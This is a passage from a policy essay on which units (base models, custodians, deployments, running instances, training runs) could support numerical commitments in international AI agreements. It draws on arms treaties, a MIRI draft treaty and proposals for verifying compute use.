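Someone who favours counting instances could accept all this and still argue that instances are the closest measure of AI at work. State A and State B would each declare one base model, but a count of sessions would show how much more State A uses its model. They could add that states do not need to count sessions directly, because every session needs chips and electricity, so a limit on hardware would also limit instances, however the operator divides them up.

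The first half of the reply is right, at least for the quantity of work, but the second half is right only for a given type of chip, model and task. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Artificial Analysis's results for two generations of Nvidia hardware. The newer GB300 system sustained 61,400 agents per megawatt of chip power, and the older H200 sustained 2,600. A country limited to ten megawatts could therefore run 26,000 agents on the old chips or 614,000 on the new ones. A limit on the number of chips would constrain the number of agents even less, because the GB300 sustained 57.5 agents per chip and the H200 sustained 1.4.

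Some of this difference may come from software. Nvidia submitted its own settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis prepared those for the H200 and cautions that they may have more room for improvement. This is also a problem for a hardware limit, because better settings let the same equipment run more agents. Artificial Analysis saw settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after the model's release.

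Negotiators could revise the limit as technology improves, or state it in computing power and stop converting it into a number of agents. The physical limit is also moving. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A limit on data centres would also miss instances on private devices. State A's small model takes up four gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so anyone with an ordinary laptop can run it.

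### How instances score

An operator with good logs can count replicas or sessions accurately once negotiators have fixed the meaning of "instance", the speed and the period. Without these rules, honest officials in State A could report anything from 500 to 20 million instances. Counts of persistent agents are the least definite. Copying an agent's notes to a second machine creates two agents with the same past, and there is no agreement on whether an agent survives a change of model.

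The number of running instances is easier to change than any of the other counts. Operators start and stop replicas every day for commercial reasons, and changing one speed setting can double the number of sessions. A state could therefore lower its count for an inspection without hiding anything.

Instances are also hard to check, because a session leaves no trace except in records the operator controls. Inspectors could more easily confirm how many chips a large site has, and they might be able to use the methods Baker and colleagues propose to determine whether the site trains models or runs them. That would give them an upper limit on the number of sessions there, but the actual number could be far lower.

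Running instances are a more relevant unit than the others if a rival wants to know how much AI is currently working for a country, but a less relevant one if the rival is worried about what the AI can do. For example, one country could have 100,000 sessions answering questions about train times, while another has 500 agents designing its next model.

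## Whether any unit can support a numerical commitment

State A has from 0 to 20 million AIs, depending on the unit counted. The table compares the counts and shows how well each unit meets the four tests drawn from arms treaties.

| Unit | State A's count | Determinate | Hard to change | Checkable | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 1, or 2 with the distilled model | Mostly, above an agreed size | Hard to add, but nobody can prove a removal | New runs, fairly well | To future ability more than present use |
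| Complete stored copies | 180, or 680 with the replicas | Poorly | No | Declared copies only | Hardly |
| Custodians | 1 | Yes, once defined | Fairly | Declared holders only | To the risk of theft |
| Derivatives | From 0 to about 5,000 | Poorly | No | Public ones, in part | A few of them, very |
| Deployments | From 2 to 1,051 | Poorly | No, because operators can split and merge entries | Public services only | Yes, but not as a total |
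| Running instances | 500 replicas, 100,000 sessions or 20 million accounts | Only with an agreed meaning, speed and moment | No | Only an upper limit | To the amount of work, not to ability |

Counts of base models and custodians are the most stable, but they don't show how much AI a country is using. Counts of deployments and running instances reflect use more closely, but an operator can change either in an afternoon. These weaknesses matter more for a limit than for a declaration meant only to provide information.

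### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic could argue that no counting rule will fix this:

1. A number restrains a state only if exceeding it is costly or noticeable.
2. Another copy, derivative or session is neither.
3. Another base model is costly, but the number of base models does not show how much AI a state can use.
4. Therefore no software unit can, on its own, support a ceiling on AI power.

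The sceptic's argument leaves out custodians and deployments, which are harder to dismiss. A new custodian needs contracts and secure storage, and customers notice a new public service. But State A would still have one custodian if it ran ten times as many replicas, and a deployment counts once whether it has a hundred users or a million. The omission therefore doesn't weaken the argument, because these counts, like the count of base models, can stay the same while use grows.

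### Warning without restraint

States can benefit from exchanging numbers even if the numbers don't limit what anyone does. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. Each could train as much as it liked, but would have to accept monitoring of these runs. Daley regards such warning as a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but still useful because it makes surprises less damaging.

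Daley finds the bargain plausible if both governments expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. If a large lead would be decisive, a warning helps the country that is behind, and the country ahead has little reason to give one. A declaration can therefore avoid the sceptic's argument by promising only information, but both governments must want the warning.

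The sceptic also treats the state as a single actor. Most AI developers are companies, and if a company broke a legal limit, its own engineers would see it, even if the extra item cost nothing. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest rewarding insiders who report violations. They cite the American securities regulator, which can pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Such rewards could make a violation noticeable even if it cost little. They would help much less if the government wanted the limit broken, because, as Wasil and colleagues concede, it could stop employees from contacting inspectors.

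### Running a copy takes chips

Storing another copy of M costs almost nothing, but running one takes scarce hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. It puts the memory of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at 1,280 gigabytes and their cost at about 500,000 dollars. At 4 bits per weight, M needs at least seven such chips, which would cost about 220,000 dollars at that rough price, before the operator adds memory for users' text. State A's 500 replicas would need at least 3,500 chips, costing about 110 million dollars.

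Such large spending is hard to hide, so the sceptic is wrong about large numbers of running instances. But the money pays for the chips, and once State A has them, another session on a half-empty replica costs very little. The developer can also replace M with a smaller model and run many more replicas on the same equipment.

A government can also run a few instances cheaply. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. One such cluster can hold two 4-bit copies of M with 280 gigabytes to spare. A ministry could run a group of agents there for the price of a house, and the draft treaty would not require it to declare the chips.

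### Limiting the next model

A limit on new training runs could restrain what states can do later, even though the sceptic is right that the number of base models is a poor measure of present use. Scher and colleagues argue that recent advances in AI have come mainly from using more computation in training. If that continues, a state that cannot carry out larger runs will find it harder to build more capable models, however many copies it makes of the old ones.

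Better methods would weaken such a limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little under four years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixtieth of what M took, could produce a model about as good as M. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required to about a seventh.

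If training methods improved threefold every year, negotiators would have to lower a size threshold by two-thirds every year to keep pace. Each cut would put more training runs above the threshold, so the count of models above it would rise even if developers trained exactly as before. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, but no count of software covers such research. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities without another training run, by computing for longer when they answer.

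The sceptic's argument therefore holds against a ceiling on the AI that states can use today. It does not apply to a limit on training runs, because such a limit concerns future models and a large run needs a great many chips for weeks or months. But the limit restrains a state only while large runs remain the main route to better models.

### A fixed number per site

START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile because nobody could see the warheads themselves. Negotiators could try the same for running instances and attribute, say, 25 replicas to every declared site. State A has 20 sites, so it would be counted as having 500 replicas, which happens to be correct. If its developer moved all the chips to two large sites, the count would fall to 50, although the same replicas were still running. A country with a hundred small sites would be counted as having 2,500.

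A fairer rule would attribute one replica to every seven H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips. State A could then no longer lower its count by moving equipment, but the count would only measure hardware. A rival that already knew State A had 3,500 chips would learn nothing more from a declaration of 500 replicas.

The conversion would also go out of date. In Artificial Analysis's tests, a newer Nvidia system sustained about 40 times as many agents per chip as an older one, so a figure agreed for the older chips would be far too low for the newer ones. An operator can also double the number of sessions with a software update, which satellites can't detect. Under START I, by contrast, a government generally had to flight-test a new missile with more warheads before it could rely on them, and the other side could observe the flight.

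An attribution rule modelled on SALT II would avoid this by classifying models instead of counting them. If any version of M had shown a dangerous ability in a test, every version would count as having it, just as every missile of a type counted as multiple-warhead once one had been flown with multiple warheads. State A could then not reassure others by declaring only its least dangerous version. Hacker and Holweg's presumption that a distilled model has its teacher's abilities is similar. But such a rule relies on evaluation results, and a developer that feared the label could skip the test.

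### Five kinds of promise

A **ceiling** could apply to base models above a set size. If State A were limited to ten, it could train M further for years and still report it as one model, as the European Commission's lifecycle rule would allow. A ceiling on custodians could limit the risk of theft, but a state could comply by having one company take over the others and leave their copies in place.

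A ceiling of zero is much easier to apply than a ceiling of ten. If states ban all training runs above a certain size, any such run is a breach, and nobody has to decide whether two models count as one. Scher and colleagues use a ban of this kind and compare it with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons each. Both limit the size of each run or test, so there is no total to count.

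States could still evade the ban by dividing the work. In the MIRI draft, training runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and 16 H100s can complete a run of that size in about a week. The draft bans any later training run above 10²³ FLOP on models that existed before the treaty, but its definition of a training run does not settle whether successive runs on one model count together. If they do not, someone with 16 chips could take State A's small model past 10²³ FLOP with eleven runs in under twelve weeks, without having to report any of them.

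A **freeze** on new base models would not require governments to agree on how many they already have. SALT I froze silos in this way but allowed better missiles in old silos. A freeze on pre-training runs would likewise let State A keep improving M. The MIRI draft would prevent most of this by limiting further training to 10²³ FLOP. For M, that is about 17 billion tokens, or one six-hundredth of its original training. The European Commission's threshold, one-third of the original training compute, is 200 times higher for M.

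A state could also rush several runs through before a freeze began. The greater difficulty may be political, because a freeze preserves whatever lead exists on the day it starts. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place.

A commitment to reduce numbers would be hard to apply to any software unit. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which listed by name the warships that each navy had to scrap, and START I, which required each side to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Scrapping a battleship destroys it, but State A could delete a model and keep a hidden copy. State A could instead promise to close half of its 1,000 public services. Other governments could confirm the closures, but the operators could continue to use the model privately.

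The MIRI draft is strict, but it does not try to reduce the number of existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using weights already released, and they would let companies keep running existing versions of services such as ChatGPT.

A ratio between two countries needs a measure that means much the same in both, as a ton of warship displacement did in 1922. If State A has M and State B has one base model that barely passes the threshold, their ratio of base models is still 1:1. If the ratio counts sessions, each operator can double its figure by changing one speed setting, so two equal countries could report anything from 1:2 to 2:1. Total training computation per year would be a better basis, but the country with better methods would get more from its share. An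 unequal ratio would also meet Salib's objection.

A duty to give notice of each new item suits large training runs best, because they are far rarer than new services or derivatives. A state could undermine the duty by declaring a run just below the threshold and then extending it, by dividing a run among companies in several countries, or by reporting late. Daley points out that if monitors detect a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they provide information but no warning.

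Notification may give little warning even if everyone complies. M's training would take about 18 days on 100,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of their rated speed, and almost six months on 10,000. In the faster case, a two-week notification deadline like the European Commission's could use up most of the training time if it started with the run. A duty to report therefore has to fall some weeks before a run begins, when the developer may still be changing its plans.

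### What the proposals count

Proposals for limiting AI mostly count training runs or chips, and rarely finished software. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that they regulate AI above a threshold of training computation, generally one lower than the thresholds in existing laws. Their drafters disagree about whether to include computation used after pre-training or while a model answers users. An early example, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

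Daley's case involves training runs on an agreed set of chips. Developers and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint secretariat would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if they did not match. Daley chose large runs because they are visible industrial events that need chips, power and coordination, and leave evidence before the model is finished. The article treats training computation as a workable near-term warning sign, not a permanent measure of capability.

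Daley does not set the threshold or say how to add up a run that several companies share, and expects such details to be political. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than a finding from seismology, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. For AI, governments would similarly have to agree on how large a hidden run monitors must be able to detect, how reliably, and how soon.

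The MIRI draft goes further than Daley's and attaches different duties to runs of different sizes.

| Size of a new training run | Duty under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with the training code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Below 10²² FLOP | None |

Governments would also give an international body a list of all chip clusters larger than 16 H100s and update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, whereas computation is fairly easy to define and measure.

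An appendix to the draft, which sketches how states might work up to the full treaty, does include a count of models. At an early stage, the United States and China would notify each other of training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Other countries could voluntarily disclose how many data centres and large models they have. Disclosing the number of models is meant to build confidence, and the later articles on training and chips do not limit that number. This fits the sceptic's conclusion well, though Scher and colleagues do not present it as a lesson about units.

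Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods, including satellite images, customs records, energy data and inspections, for detecting unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. None is designed to find a stored copy of a model. Even for training, much of the evidence still comes from developers. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that current rules based on training computation rely on self-reporting, and that an international agreement would face the same problem at higher stakes. They argue that cryptography could let a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing the secrets behind it.

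Researchers disagree about the value of better verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate. Daley warns that better monitoring can have the opposite effect, because the analysis that detects a forbidden run can also reveal how a laboratory works. The inspected state then restricts access, the other side becomes more doubtful, and its politicians demand more intrusive checks. Both could be right, since a method that answers one narrow question is less threatening than a general improvement in surveillance. Daley proposes building monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected state see what they collected.

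Some proposals do not count items. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers) proposes placing inspectors inside laboratories, and *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling when models above a given level of capability appear.

### A declaration without a total

States could combine the more useful units in one declaration that lists base models, names custodians and describes services, but gives no total number of AIs.

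| Part | State A's entry |
|---|---|
| Base models | M, with its size, training computation and date, and a fingerprint of its weights |
| Custodians | The developer, which holds M at 20 sites |
| Services | The main public services and types of government use, each with the models it may call |
| Shared annex of published models | The small model, with a note that the developer distilled it from M |

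Other governments could partly check each part of a declaration against the others. If State B described a translation service but did not list the model behind it, they would know to ask which model it used. If State B listed a service that used M, they could ask whether the service called M through State A's developer or ran its own copy. They would not know to ask either question from a count of base models or services alone.

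States could compile some of this from records they already keep. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's mandatory registration and testing system as part of the most extensive AI regulation in the world, and American agencies list their own uses of AI. Both sets of records have large gaps, but a declaration that gives no total can include an incomplete list of services if it states what is missing.

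Some of the checks also work better for declarations that name models than for those that give totals. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic inside a data centre and testing random samples of it, which could show that the chips run only models on an agreed list. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about verification, concludes that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods. Inspectors could use such techniques to confirm the third part of State A's declaration at sites it opens to them, but would learn nothing about chips elsewhere.

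A secret military model is the hardest case. If a government leaves the model, its custodian and its uses out of every part of the combined declaration, no contradiction would reveal the omission. Other states would have to find the training run or the data centre. The combined declaration is therefore better at exposing careless or partial omissions than well-planned ones.

It would also reveal more than a total does, because thieves could use a list of custodians to learn where to look. Governments might therefore exchange that list confidentially, as the MIRI draft proposes for its annual reports on the most consequential systems. Those reports would cover each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centres, but not its weights or algorithms. Confidentiality does not protect against the government that receives the list, which may be the most likely thief.

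A declaration without a number does not commit a state to any quantity, but it can still be binding. A state that promises to list every base model above a set size breaks that promise if it omits one. Negotiators could add one numerical duty, to give notice of each new training run above the same size, without having to decide how many AIs a state has. Journalists and rival ministries would add up the entries, so the parties would have to agree that such totals have no legal meaning.

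They would also have to decide how often to update the list. With yearly updates, a state could train a model such as M and use it for months before anyone else heard of it. Weekly updates would give earlier notice, but after a year or two a rival could work out how often State A's developer starts a large run, how long each takes and when its chips are busy.
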